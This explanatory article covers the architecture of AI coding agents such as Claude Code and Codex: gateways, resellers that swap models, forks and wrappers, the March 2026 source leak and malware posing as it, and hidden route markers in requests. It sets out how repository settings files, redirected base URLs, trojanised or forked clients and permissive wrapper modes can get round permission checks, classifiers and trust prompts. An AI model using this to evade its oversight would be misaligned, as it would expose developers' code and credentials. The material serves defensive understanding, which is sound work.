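# Forked and redirected AI coding tools, and repository configuration files as a way to attack them

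## What are the parts of an AI coding tool, and which of them can be swapped?

A coding agent is an AI system that reads a codebase, edits files and runs commands to carry out a developer's request. Well-known examples are Claude Code (from Anthropic), Codex (from OpenAI), Cursor and OpenCode. Earlier AI assistants mostly suggested a few lines in the open file, and the developer decided what to do with them. A coding agent works across the whole repository, the folder that holds a project's code and its history. It runs the tests, reads the errors, changes the code and runs the tests again.

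An AI coding tool such as Claude Code or Codex consists of a client, a backend and configuration. The client is the program that the developer installs, and it normally contains no language model. It contacts a server, the backend, which returns the model's responses, and then carries out the actions they call for on the developer's machine. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* similarly distinguishes the model, which reasons, from a surrounding layer that supplies the tools and manages what the model sees. Some of the configuration comes with the repository. Somebody can replace any of the three parts without changing the others, and the developer may see no difference on the screen.

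### From a sentence to a command

Suppose a developer starts a client such as Claude Code in a project folder and types "fix the failing test". According to Anthropic, Claude Code might then run the test suite, read the error output, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. Most of those steps involve a round trip between two machines.

The client begins by assembling a request. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, gives an unusually full account of this from inside OpenAI. Codex builds a package with three main parts:

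- The instructions tell the model how to behave, and by default they ship with the client.
- The tools are a list of actions that the model may request, each with a description and the parameters it takes. One of them runs a shell command, the kind of command a developer would type into a terminal.
- The input is a list of messages. It opens with the rules on file access, network access and when to ask the user for permission. Any standing instructions from the user or the project follow, then the current folder and shell, and finally the sentence that the developer typed.

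The client sends the package as a web request with the developer's credential, such as an API key, in a header. In Codex, this first request need not include any source code. The client sends code later, in pieces, as the model's output calls for it.

The backend turns the package into a prompt and runs the model. It returns either a final message for the developer or a tool call, the structured part of a response that tells the client to run a command or edit a file. In Bolin's example, the call names the shell tool and gives a command that prints the README file, the folder to run it in, and an identifier. For the failing test, the command would start the test suite. A tool call is only text in an agreed format, so nothing happens on the developer's machine until the client reads it and runs the command. The client then adds the output to the conversation under the same identifier and sends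 the conversation back, so the model can use the error message in its next response. This cycle repeats, possibly hundreds of times, until a response contains no tool call.

Codex does not keep the conversation on the server between requests, so each new request repeats the earlier messages, tool calls and outputs until the conversation grows so long that the client has it condensed. A single request late in the conversation can therefore contain most of what the agent has read, including source files and command output.

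Claude Code has similarly wide access. According to Anthropic, it can access the files in the project folder and its subfolders, as well as the current git branch with its uncommitted changes and recent commits, and it can run any command that the developer could run from the terminal.

*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) represents a response as a pair, r = ⟨r_txt, r_act⟩, where r_txt is the explanation the developer reads and r_act specifies which tools to call, with which arguments and in which order. Only r_act determines what is executed. A response can therefore describe a harmless repair in its text but carry a different command in its action part, and the client will still treat it as well formed.

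### Where the permission mode comes in

The client can stop a tool call before executing it. Claude Code first runs any hooks, which are commands or other handlers that the client runs automatically at fixed moments. Anthropic specifies that a hook can block a call, but that a call approved by a hook is still subject to the "deny" and "ask" rules, which are checked next. If no rule covers the call, Claude Code applies the permission mode, the setting that determines which actions the agent may take without asking.

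In Manual mode, the developer approves the test run and then the edit. In Accept edits mode, the edit needs no approval, but the test command still does. Plan mode lets the agent investigate and propose a repair but not change the source code. Another mode skips nearly all approval prompts, but explicit deny rules still apply.

According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, new interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal and in the editor VS Code now start in auto mode by default, where a second model, a classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. Older descriptions of AI coding tools tend to assume that a person approves each step. Claude Code can have the server do this review as part of the ordinary model request, and recent versions do so by default even when the request goes through a gateway, a forwarding service that an organisation runs or approves. If the server reports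 that it does not review the session, the client sends separate classifier requests instead. If no verdict arrives, the client denies the action. This design is sensible for a faulty connection but protects less against a dishonest intermediary, because the verdict comes back by the same route as the tool call under review.

Approving a command also does little to limit what it can reach once it starts. Anthropic warns that an approved shell command can write anywhere the user's account can. Restricting that requires a sandbox, a boundary that the operating system enforces. Even a sandbox may cover only part of the agent. Codex's sandbox applies to its own shell tool, and Bolin notes that tools from other sources have to enforce their own limits.

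### Which client, which backend, whose configuration

The permission check is code in the client, so it matters which client is running. OpenAI publishes the source code of Codex, so anyone can build a modified copy, called a fork. A fork could keep the same screen and commands but change or remove the check.

The backend is chosen separately from the client. Anthropic's *Enterprise deployment overview* describes the same Claude Code client getting its responses from Anthropic directly, from Amazon Bedrock, Google Vertex AI, or Microsoft Foundry, or through a gateway. The base URL setting determines which address the client contacts. Codex also works with any server that implements the interface it uses, and Bolin notes that such a server may assemble the model's prompt in its own way. Knowing that a company uses Claude Code therefore identifies the program on the laptop, assuming it is the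 official build, but not who receives the code.

A gateway is the address that the client treats as its backend, while the corporate proxy that many companies already have handles outbound traffic in general, for monitoring or network policy. Traffic passes through both. Companies have good reasons to use gateways, such as setting budgets, tracking usage and centralizing sign-in. "Router" is the broader term for a service that forwards model requests and can read and change them.

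Encryption does not remove this exposure. Claude Code protects its traffic with TLS, the protocol that secures ordinary websites, but only between the client and the server it connects to. If that server is a router, the protection stops there. Fu and colleagues describe how the router ends the client's connection, holds the prompts, repository context and tool calls in readable form, and opens a new connection to the model provider. An eavesdropper on the network cannot read the traffic on either connection, but the router's operator can read all of it. The model provider has similar access, which it needs to run the model. Defra's *Claude Code*, a guide from the British environment ministry, states that Anthropic can read users' prompts and responses to provide the service. Even with encryption, the exposure depends on who operates the server where the connection ends.

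That leaves the configuration, which can come from the developer, the employer or whoever wrote the repository.

### Hooks, MCP servers, the trust prompt and the levels of settings

Hooks let a team attach its own automation to the client, such as formatting each file after an edit or running a script when a session starts. Anthropic stresses that hooks run at fixed points rather than relying on the model to trigger them. A hook therefore runs reliably whether the team or someone else added it.

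An MCP server is a program that gives the agent extra tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI tools to systems such as databases, ticket systems and browsers. Some servers run remotely. For a local server, the configuration names a program, and the client starts it on the developer's machine. A project can list its MCP servers in a `.mcp.json` file, and Anthropic recommends that one central team write this file and commit it to the codebase so that everyone benefits.

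This is convenient, but it also means that a stranger's repository can come with its own configuration. The main defence is the trust prompt, which a client shows before it works in a new folder. Until the developer agrees, Claude Code holds back some of the repository's settings, including most environment variables (named values that programs read when they run) and rules that pre-approve actions. Rules that forbid actions apply at once. Servers in `.mcp.json` have a separate approval prompt. Google's *Trusted Folders* describes similar protections in Gemini CLI, another terminal client: a restricted "safe mode" that ignores the workspace's settings in untrusted folders, and a dialog that flags dangerous settings, such as one that turns off the sandbox. Both designs depend heavily on one answer that the developer gives before starting work. Claude Code's trust dialog is also part of interactive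 sessions, so an automated run may never show it.

When several files set the same option, the client needs an order of precedence. Anthropic gives this one for Claude Code, from strongest to weakest:

1. Managed settings, which an administrator installs.
2. Settings that the developer passes on the command line for one session.
3. The developer's personal settings for this project.
4. The project's shared settings, in `.claude/settings.json` inside the repository.
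5. The developer's own settings for all projects.

A settings file that comes with the repository overrides a preference the developer has set for all projects, unless the developer sets that preference again for that project. For example, the repository's file can start a terminal session in Accept edits mode for someone whose general preference is Manual. It cannot turn on auto mode, and since version 2.1.257 it can no longer turn on the mode that skips the questions. The client merges lists, so a trusted repository can add pre-approved commands to the developer's own list without replacing anything in it.

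Managed settings are the level that a repository cannot override. Anthropic's *Managed settings* describes a few exceptions, where a stricter value from a lower level still applies for some security-sensitive options.

### Files that the client obeys and files that the model reads

Configuration files have multiplied so quickly that defenders have begun to classify them. In *Beyond source code*, which Google published in May, Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra (2026) sort the files around a coding agent into those that execute, instruct, connect and extend. The examples below come from samples they examined.

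| Group | What the file can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Executes | Run commands during normal project work, such as opening or debugging a project | `tasks.json`, which defines tasks for a code editor |
| Instructs | Give the model persistent guidance | `SKILL.md`, which describes how to do a particular job |
| Connects | Set permissions, tools and external addresses | `settings.json`, which configures Claude Code |
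| Extends | Add third-party code to the editor or browser | A VS Code extension package |

The groups overlap. Claude Code's `settings.json` is listed under "connects", but it can also contain hooks, which execute. So the scheme works better as a checklist of effects to look for than as a way to assign each file to one group.

How an attack would work depends partly on what processes the file. The client's code reads a settings file, such as `.claude/settings.json` or `.mcp.json`, looks for particular keys and does what they specify. If a key defines a hook and the client accepts the file, the hook runs regardless of the model's judgement. An attacker who exploits a vulnerability in how the client handles settings files may therefore not need to manipulate the model.

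An instruction file, such as `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, is prose addressed to the model. Anthropic explains that Claude Code delivers `CLAUDE.md` as part of the conversation, after the system prompt (the client's own standing instructions). Codex likewise puts its standing user instructions in messages with the "user" role, which it also gives to the developer's typed request. The model may follow the text, misread it or disregard it. If the text leads the model to request a command, the tool call still has to pass the client's permission check.

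A team may want to keep the agent away from `.env` files, where developers often store passwords and keys. The instruction "never open .env files" in `CLAUDE.md` works only if the model complies every time. A deny rule in a settings file makes the client refuse the read, whatever the model requests. Deny rules are more limited for shell commands. Anthropic cautions that they match the command as written, and there is usually more than one way to write a command that prints a file.

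## How is a coding tool pointed at a different backend, and why do developers do it?

A settings file can also contain the base URL. Changing that one value sends a whole Claude Code session to a different backend, without any change to Anthropic's client.

### How redirection works

Claude Code reads the address of its backend from an environment variable named `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL`. A developer can set it in the terminal before starting the client or store it in a settings file, and an administrator can distribute it to a whole company. Claude Code then adds `/v1/messages` to the new address and sends its requests there. The cycle of tool calls and results continues as before.

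For this to work, the new server has to accept requests and return responses in the format of Anthropic's API, the interface through which programs use its models. Developers call such a server API-compatible. According to Anthropic's *Claude Code gateway compatibility guide*, the only path that the server must provide in this format is `/v1/messages`. A second path, for counting tokens (the fragments of text by which providers measure and bill usage), is optional, and without it Claude Code estimates the count from the number of characters. The response normally has to arrive as a complete, ordered stream of events, or the client treats it as a dropped connection. The server doesn't need to use a Claude model to meet these requirements. Anthropic states that Claude Code treats the server as the Claude API and "can't tell which upstream you forward to".

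The operator of the new server normally issues a key, which the developer stores in a second variable and Claude Code sends in a header with each request. Anthropic explains that if the developer changes only the base URL, a saved claude.ai login stays active. The login's token then goes to the new address. A company gateway may need that token to pass the request on to Anthropic, but a dishonest operator could steal it.

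Many backends do not accept Anthropic's format, so developers put a translating router in front of them. One open-source example is agentgateway, which can run on the developer's own machine. The base URL then points to `localhost`, a computer's name for itself. The router receives Claude Code's request, converts it to the backend's format, and converts the response back. According to agentgateway's documentation, its primary use with Claude Code is reaching models from outside Anthropic, including those running on vLLM or Ollama, two programs for serving models on one's own hardware. A `localhost` address therefore gives little indication of where the code goes. The code may never leave the laptop if the router sends it to Ollama there, but a router at the same address could also forward it to a company abroad.

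Codex can be redirected too, since it works with any server that implements the interface it uses, as Bolin described. That interface's format differs from Anthropic's, so a server built to imitate one provider does not automatically work with the other's client.

### What stays the same on screen, and what changes

The client draws the screen, asks for permission and edits the files, so all of that looks the same after a redirect. In Claude Code, developers can check for a redirect with the `/status` command, which, according to Anthropic, shows a line labelled "Anthropic base URL" only when someone has set a gateway address. A developer who never runs the command may never learn of the change, and the command shows only the first address on the route.

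The developer's code and command output now go to whoever runs the server at that address. A few requests still go straight to Anthropic, such as a check on whether a web page's domain is safe to fetch. Traffic to Anthropic on the company network therefore does not prove that the tool is sending the session there.

The operator also decides which model responds. The client sends a model name, but the server is free to ignore it.

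Several features depend on the server as well:

- **Context window.** This is the amount of text that a model can process at once. For a model name it does not recognise, Claude Code assumes one million tokens. If the real window is smaller, someone has to correct the setting, or the conversation can outgrow the model.
- **Newer model features.** Claude Code requests many of these with a header and a matching field in the body of the request. Anthropic explains that a gateway which removes only the header causes an error, while removing both turns the feature off quietly.
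- **Tool search.** Claude Code normally lets the model look up MCP tools as it needs them. If the backend rejects this, the client can retry with every tool loaded at the start.
- **Tool streaming.** Claude Code turns off the finer-grained form by default behind a custom base URL.
- **Health data.** Sessions through a gateway do not qualify for Anthropic's HIPAA configuration, which is for customers subject to the American law on health records.

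When a feature is rejected, Claude Code often recovers by repeating the request without it. This keeps the session working, but the developer may lose capabilities without being told. If the results get worse, the developer can't easily tell from the screen whether the gateway removed a feature or the operator changed the model.

### Why developers and companies redirect

Much redirection is routine administration. Anthropic's *Connect Claude Code to an LLM gateway* describes an organisation issuing its own credential to each developer in place of a personal claude.ai login. The provider bills usage to the organisation's account at API rates rather than to the developers' subscriptions. The organisation can also revoke a credential without affecting anyone's personal account.

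Cloud providers offer another route. A company that runs its systems on Amazon's cloud can use Claude through Bedrock, pay through its existing Amazon account, sign in with its existing credentials and keep records in Amazon's audit log. Anthropic lists comparable arrangements for Google and Microsoft, each with a choice of several regions. Google's version was called Vertex AI and has since been renamed Agent Platform. In all of these services, the model is still Claude, and it is provided under a contract that the company can read.

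Other developers like the client but knowingly switch it to another provider's model, often because it costs less. *Claude Code Integration*, from LLM Gateway, a company that sells access to many models, tells developers to set an address, a key and the model name `deepseek-v4-flash`, then check the setup by having Claude Code edit a file and run a test. A personal blog post, *Use custom LLM providers in Claude Code*, reports that the Chinese model providers Kimi, DeepSeek, Qwen and Z.ai supply their own instructions for Claude Code.

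Anthropic tolerates some of this, but it does not endorse, maintain or audit other companies' gateway products. It also does not support using Claude Code with non-Claude models through any gateway. A company that chooses such a setup has to vet it itself.

### The market in resold access

Resellers use the same setting to sell developers something they cannot get directly, or cannot get as cheaply. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, Qian's investigation for the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes the Chinese market in what developers there call "transfer stations" (中转站). A transfer station is a server outside China that forwards a client's requests to Anthropic and returns the responses. The customer enters the station's address as the base URL and pays through WeChat or Alipay.

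Demand comes partly from regional restrictions. Anthropic does not offer Claude in mainland China. In September 2025 it also barred organisations that are more than half owned by companies headquartered in unsupported regions, wherever those organisations operate. In April 2026 it began requiring a photo ID and a live selfie from selected users. The customers Qian describes include individual developers using Claude Code or Codex, as well as professors, students, hobbyists and companies.

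Price matters at least as much. Qian reports that a dollar's worth of tokens usually sells for one yuan, and puts the discount at 70 to 90 percent. *Why are the tokens so cheap in China?*, a post by a Chinese contributor to the forum LessWrong, describes dozens of relay services on the shopping site Taobao charging a fifth to a tenth of the official price. Neither source is a systematic price survey, but they agree on the order of magnitude.

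Qian reports three explanations for such prices, which people in the trade call "one fish, three meals". The first is cheap supply, for example when several customers share one flat-rate subscription. Some supply comes from accounts bought with stolen cards, though Qian could not establish how much. The second is giving customers less than they pay for, by using a weaker model or running up the number of tokens. The third is selling the logs. A coding agent's logs are valuable for training other models because they contain real engineering problems, source code and solutions that a person has checked.

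The operator can keep the logs, but the evidence that operators sell them is thin. Qian reports that Chinese developer communities say such sales happen in at least some cases, and that datasets of Claude's output circulate online without a clear origin, but she calls systematic harvesting unverified. Later in the article she writes that the data "demonstrably enters downstream markets", which goes further than the evidence she gives.

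Qian distinguishes transfer stations from services such as OpenRouter, which also put many models behind one address but charge standard rates under open agreements with the providers. The client connects to both in the same way, so the developer has to judge them by their contracts and operators.

### Two settings files on VirusTotal

Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra found two examples of redirection among files submitted to VirusTotal, Google's service for checking suspicious files. Both were `settings.json` files for Claude Code. One set `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` to `api.awstore.cloud` and the other to `api.kiro.cheap`, and each contained an API key. Either file would make an unmodified Claude Code send its requests to a third-party proxy. Google describes the two samples as unrelated.

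The awstore file also appears to have suppressed telemetry, error reporting and cost warnings. Google describes these settings while discussing awstore, and suggests that they were meant to make the tool seem to be working normally. That is plausible, but only the cost warnings would clearly have reached the developer. Claude Code's telemetry goes to Anthropic, so turning it off mainly reduces what Anthropic can learn about the session. A reseller with its own price list could also have an ordinary reason to hide cost figures based on Anthropic's prices.

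Google investigated awstore.cloud further and found a group of similar domains on the same infrastructure, many with names that suggested cryptocurrency, finance or technology. It found no verifiable legal entity. Customers could reach the operator only through Discord and Telegram, and pay only in cryptocurrency through outside marketplaces. At the time, no security vendor had formally flagged the public sites as malicious. Google does not say who runs `api.kiro.cheap`.

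Google established where the files would send a session, and that at least one destination belonged to an operator whom a customer could not easily hold to account. It did not report seeing either service steal code or alter a response. Someone who had knowingly bought cheap access would need a similar file containing the reseller's address and a key. The same file would be an attack if it reached a developer who had not asked for it, for example inside a repository, and the file's text alone does not show which happened. In both cases, Claude Code would send the embedded key instead of the developer's own Anthropic login, which could protect that login, but the operator would still receive the source code and any passwords the agent read.

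### Evidence that resellers swap the model

A customer who pays for one model may get another. The customer sends a model name and receives text, and nothing in the exchange proves which model produced it (*One Token Is Enough*, 2026). Asking the model to identify itself does not help. Tian (2026) found in *Contagious Fingerprints* that a DeepSeek model called itself ChatGPT in 64 percent of fresh conversations, and that a suitable system prompt made every substitute claim the name of the model it had replaced.

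Auditors instead send many test questions and look for statistical patterns in the responses. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, write the responses of a suspect service as a mixture:

Q = (1 − ε)P + εR

P is the distribution of responses from the model the customer requested, R is the distribution from a cheaper model, and ε is the share of requests sent to the cheaper one. If ε is 1, the service has replaced the requested model entirely. If ε is 0.3, three requests in ten go to the cheaper model, and an auditor has to find those responses among mostly genuine ones. A coding agent makes many requests per task, so both models could end up working on the same repair.

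The most detailed audit of resellers comes from Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*. They use the term "shadow APIs" for services that resell access to proprietary models in restricted regions without documenting where the requests go. They identified 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers and audited three, which they labelled A, E and H. With eight models at each, that made 24 endpoints. A method called LLMmap compared the responses with a database of known models and picked the closest match. In 11 cases, or 45.83 percent, it picked a different model from the one named:

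| Model the customer requested | Closest match | Service |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | A, E |
| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | H |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma-2-9B | H |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | A, H |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | A |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | A |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | H |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | Gemini-2.5-flash | A, E |

The GPT-5 result is the clearest sign of a swap for profit, because GLM-4-9B is a small open model. But in the last three rows, which cover four of the 11 failures, the fingerprint matched a larger or newer model than the customer requested. Those cases may come from careless routing or errors in the method, so a failed fingerprint test does not necessarily mean that the customer was served a cheaper model.

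Measurement error alone is unlikely to explain all 11. When Zhang and colleagues tested LLMmap on endpoints whose real models they knew, it wrongly flagged 3 percent of the honest cases and missed 5 percent of the swaps. With a 3 percent false alarm rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one false alarm on average. But the test covered only three kinds of swap, and the researchers stress that a match supports an identification but doesn't prove it.

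In this study, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82 percent on a set of medical exam questions through Google's own API and about 37 percent through the three resellers. Something was badly wrong with the resellers' service, but LLMmap's fingerprints identified the model as Gemini-2.5-flash at all three. Qian, who also says that the researchers audited all 17 services, nonetheless cites this much-quoted result as evidence of model swapping.

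A swap may also go unnoticed in everyday use until the work becomes difficult. Qwen2.5-7B, the apparent substitute for GPT-4o-mini at service H, scored 42.93 percent on graduate-level science questions, compared with 44.61 percent for the real model. On competition mathematics, it scored 3.33 percent, compared with 14.44 percent for the real model.

Zhang and colleagues did not test any Claude model, but Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) did in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*. They put 55 test questions to each model five times at ten commercial gateways and trained a classifier to recognise each model by features such as the correctness of its answers and the length of its reasoning steps. Six of the gateways offered Claude Sonnet 4.0, a version that Anthropic has since superseded. The classifier recognised 97 percent of responses from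 the official API as that model. One gateway matched this figure, two scored 87 and 83 percent, and the other three scored much lower, at 71, 63 and 58 percent. These percentages do not measure how many requests went to another model, since a gateway that altered the prompts or settings might also lower the score.

Their other tests are also relevant to coding agents. In a 25-turn conversation with GPT-4o, repeated five times, the model recalled two early details at every checkpoint through the official API, but through one gateway it recalled them at turn 24 in only one of the five runs. Either a swapped model or a gateway that silently cuts off old messages could cause this. The official API also reported 48.7 percent of the input as cached, meaning already processed and therefore cheaper, compared with 0 to 35 percent at the gateways. Caching matters for coding agents because they keep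 resending the same conversation. Eight gateways charged what their published prices implied, but one charged 62.8 percent more.

Some differences have a less suspicious cause. Zhang, Zhang and Qin compared providers that served the same model and could tell them apart in 14 of 15 pairs, because the providers had compressed the model's numbers differently (quantization) or ran it on different low-level software. *One Token Is Enough* counts aggressive quantization as a form of substitution because it saves the provider money and leaves the customer worse off, while Zhang, Zhang and Qin look only for a different model. An audit's failure rate is hard to interpret until the auditors decide whether quantization counts as substitution.

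Later methods try to allow for such variation. *API-TAIL* (2026) reports an audit that met its false-alarm criterion on all 26 ordinary honest endpoints tested and could detect a service that replaced the model in 10 percent of requests. The audit needed a few hundred requests, which cost cents, and a few minutes of computing. A company can therefore check a service cheaply, but a pass applies only to the period of the test. Zhang and colleagues give the same warning about their own results, because an operator that does not disclose its routes can change them the next day.

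## What changes when a coding tool is forked, and how do providers recognise unofficial clients?

A redirected session still runs the official client, with its permission checks in place. A replacement client may not have those checks. Developers call almost any unofficial program a "fork", a "wrapper" or a "third-party harness" (a harness is the software around a model), but these programs differ in how much of the official client they keep.

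### Forks, independent clients and wrappers

Qwen Code is an ordinary, legitimate fork of Gemini CLI, which Google publishes under a licence that permits modification. Alibaba's Qwen team made the fork in 2025 and adapted the prompts and the handling of tool calls to its own Qwen models. A client written for one company's models can mishandle tool calls that another model formats differently. Forking let the team fix this without writing a terminal interface, a file editor and a permission system from scratch.

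Even a well-run fork changes whom the user depends on. A vendor signs its builds cryptographically, so a computer can verify who made the program and that nobody has altered it since. The fork's maintainers sign their own builds or leave them unsigned. Users of the fork get the original vendor's security fixes only after those maintainers merge them.

The permission checks also depend on the fork's maintainers. An administrator's managed settings may still be on the laptop, but they have no effect if the fork doesn't read them. Claude Code can also export records of its activity through OpenTelemetry, a common standard for monitoring data, but a company would get those records from a fork only if the maintainers had kept the export. Maintainers can keep all of these controls or add stricter ones, so somebody in the company has to read the changes to know which controls the fork has.

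An independent client has its own code but calls the same model. OpenCode, Aider and Continue can use Claude this way. They never had Anthropic's signature or update channel, and they have their own permission rules and settings files. A company that has written managed settings for Claude Code has to rewrite its rules for OpenCode, as far as OpenCode supports them. If the developer uses the company's API key, the company still has the provider's usage records, but not a record of which commands ran on the laptop.

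A wrapper starts the official program and adds something around it, such as a different screen or a script. For example, the command `claude -p` runs Claude Code without its interactive screen. If the wrapper really starts the official build, it keeps the vendor's signed program, permission code and managed settings. However, there may be no person to answer the trust prompt, and the wrapper can choose a permissive mode when it starts the session. *Should Your Company Still Use Claude Code?*, an analysis for companies, recommends disabling the mode that skips approvals, which an administrator can also do for the wrapped program. An inventory that lists a genuine copy of Claude Code on a laptop does not show whether a person or a script is running it.

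A trojanised copy is a program that looks genuine but contains added malicious code. It could show the same permission questions as the original and ignore the answers, or omit its own actions from the logs. An accident at Anthropic gave criminals a pretext for offering such copies.

### The Claude Code leak of March 2026

Anthropic does not license Claude Code as open source. It distributes the client through npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages, in a compressed form that is hard for people to read. Version 2.1.88 included a source map, a file that developers use to trace compressed code back to the original. According to the security company Zscaler, the map was 59.8 MB and referred to a ZIP archive of the complete original code on Anthropic's storage. The security researcher Chaofan Shou announced the find on X on 31 March 2026. *Inside Claude Code* dates the release to 30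 March.

Zscaler traces the error to two defaults. Bun, which Anthropic used to build the client, generated the map automatically, and nobody had configured the packaging step to exclude such files. Some developers instead blamed a known bug in Bun, but AkitaOnRails' *Claude Code source code leaked* (2026) rejects this because the bug affected a server for developing web pages, and Claude Code is a terminal program. An Anthropic spokesperson, quoted in *Inside Claude Code*, called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach".

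The archive held about 513,000 lines of code in 1,906 files. It included the loop that sends requests and runs tool calls, the permission logic, hook and login handling, the system prompts, and 44 feature switches, more than 20 of them for unreleased features. It did not include the model or any customer data. Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic's Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* reported that some of the code appears to scan prompts for signs of frustration. Ong and Vikati, in *Claude Code's Leak*, counted more than 120 companies named in the code. AkitaOnRails noted the irony that the leak exposed an "Undercover Mode", which Anthropic had built to keep its internal information out of published code changes.

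Zscaler expects the leak to help attackers who write malicious repositories, since they can study exactly how the client handles hooks and permissions. That seems right, but the leak mostly saved them effort, because determined people can also analyse the compressed client, as one did three months later. OpenAI publishes the equivalent code for Codex.

Anthropic withdrew the package and sent copyright notices to some of the sites hosting copies, but the code had already spread to hundreds of public repositories. Zscaler found some with more than 84,000 stars (GitHub's bookmarks) and 82,000 forks. A GitHub fork is a copy of a repository that a user makes with one click, and most people never change theirs. The number of forks therefore reflects curiosity about the code and is a poor measure of how many modified clients are in use.

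Some developers also ported the leaked code to Rust and Python, according to Zscaler. A port recreates the program's behaviour in new code, so its authors have to rebuild every permission check, and users would have trouble noticing if one were missing. Copies and ports also started from a snapshot of the code. Anthropic had reached version 2.1.196 by the end of June, and a port would get none of its fixes unless somebody rewrote them. Zscaler adds that the leaked code remains proprietary, so a company that adopts it lacks the permission that Google's licence gave the Qwen team.

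### Malware posing as the leaked code

Zscaler's research team, ThreatLabz, found a GitHub repository that claimed to offer the leaked code as a working fork, with "unlocked" enterprise features and no message limits. It appeared near the top of Google's results for searches such as "leaked Claude Code". The download contained a program named `ClaudeCode_x64.exe`, which installed the malware Vidar and GhostSocks. Vidar steals information such as stored credentials, and GhostSocks lets criminals route their own traffic through the victim's computer.

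Trend Micro, another security company, traced the operation to a campaign that had been running since February 2026 and had imitated more than 25 software brands with the same kind of malware. The criminals added the Claude Code leak to their list in less than 24 hours. GitHub blocked one of the accounts, but a second with nearly the same name stayed active. Trend Micro later reported a third program in the download, PureLog Stealer.

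According to jacobsantos.pages.dev's *Claude Code Packaging Error Remains a Lure in an Active Campaign*, the fake repository looked popular, with 838 stars and 1,060 forks, and people downloaded the latest version of the malware at least 533 times. It is not known how many people ran it, or how many of them worked for companies with code worth stealing.

Zscaler also warns that attackers are already distributing copies of Claude Code with hidden backdoors. However, the case it documents is an installer for ordinary malware under Claude Code's name, and it does not report that the victim got a working coding agent. Antivirus software has a fair chance of catching such an installer. A working client with one small malicious change would be harder to catch, because coding agents normally read files, run commands and send code to a server.

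Official channels also carried some risk on 31 March. Zscaler reports that malicious versions of Axios, a widely used JavaScript package, were available on npm for about three hours that day. The attack was unrelated to the leak, but it could have affected people who were updating their tools.

### The January 2026 block

Anthropic had begun to block some unofficial clients before the leak, in a dispute largely over subscriptions. A Claude Max subscription cost a flat rate of up to $200 a month, while the API charges for each token. One user quoted in VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third party harnesses* estimated that a month of Claude Code could easily use over $1,000 worth of tokens at API prices. A developer who signs in with a subscription gets an OAuth token, a credential that lets a program act for the account without its password. The article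 explains that OpenCode used these logins and sent headers that made its requests look like Claude Code's.

In January 2026 these requests stopped working. Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the Claude Code team, wrote that Anthropic had "tightened our safeguards against spoofing the Claude Code harness". The new filters also banned some accounts by mistake. According to PiunikaWeb's *Anthropic reportedly blocking non official Claude API connections* (2026), Anthropic soon lifted all the bans it knew of.

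Shihipar gave technical reasons. He said unofficial clients produced unusual traffic without the telemetry that Claude Code sends, which made it hard for Anthropic to diagnose faults, set rate limits and help users. Users also tended to blame the model when one of these clients failed. He pointed developers of other tools to the API.

Many users thought the real reason for Anthropic's block was cost. On the forum Hacker News, they compared the subscription to an all-you-can-eat buffet where the restaurant controls how fast people eat. Claude Code limited the pace, while OpenCode could run an agent in a loop all night. David Heinemeier Hansson, creator of the web framework Ruby on Rails, called the block "very customer hostile", and some subscribers cancelled. Others found it mild, since Anthropic could have closed users' accounts or charged them API rates. OpenCode quickly added support for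 ChatGPT subscriptions, with OpenAI's cooperation.

Later events at least partly support the users' explanation. In May, Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) reported that Anthropic would again support outside agent tools on paid plans, but would charge their use to a separate monthly credit. A separate credit limits what heavy users cost Anthropic, but doesn't make their traffic easier to diagnose.

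The May rules also covered wrappers. *Anthropic Meters Programmatic Usage, Mythos Cracks Cyber Ranges & Pocock Re-Grills* (2026) reports that `claude -p` and the Agent SDK, Anthropic's library for building on Claude Code, now drew on the credit. Running the vendor's genuine program was therefore no longer enough to get the subscription's full allowance. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, objected that Anthropic had redefined "interactive" use as use of its own user interface. The developer Armin Ronacher found the policy at least consistent.

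The restrictions applied to subscription logins, not to independent clients as such. The site acidbath.pages.dev lists Aider and Continue as unaffected because their users pay with ordinary API keys. *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown* describes terms Anthropic published in February that allow subscription logins only in Claude Code and on Claude's own website. Google restricted subscribers that month for using their logins in OpenClaw, another outside tool, while OpenAI extended Codex subscriptions to several outside clients. Under Anthropic's terms, a company that pays for API access could let its staff use OpenCode, but an employee who used it with a personal subscription risked losing access in the middle of a project.

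Anthropic did not publish how it distinguished official clients from unofficial ones. Headers alone are weak evidence of which client sent a request, since any program can send the same ones. Developers who read the leaked code described a stronger method called native client attestation, in which a lower layer of the official program adds a computed value to each request and Anthropic's server checks it. A fork built only from the readable source would lack that layer. The feature was behind a switch in the code, so the code does not show how widely Anthropic used it or whether it played any part in January.

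### The hidden markers in the official client

Detecting imitation clients doesn't help Anthropic much against resellers, because a transfer station's customers often run the genuine client. On 30 June 2026, in *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests*, a developer writing as Thereallo (2026) described code in version 2.1.196 that dealt with this case. The code used steganography, which means hiding a message inside ordinary-looking content, to put information about the session's route in a sentence that the client sends to the model, "Today's date is 2026-06-30."

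The code worked in four steps:

1. It read the base URL. If nobody had set one, or if it pointed to Anthropic's own API, the client sent the normal sentence and stopped there.
2. Otherwise, it compared the server's name with a list of domains, and searched the name for keywords such as `deepseek`, `moonshot` and `zhipu`, which belong to Chinese AI companies.
3. It chose one of four apostrophes for the word "Today's". They look almost identical on screen, but computers store them as different characters.
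4. It checked the computer's time zone. For Asia/Shanghai or Asia/Urumqi, it wrote the date with slashes in place of hyphens.

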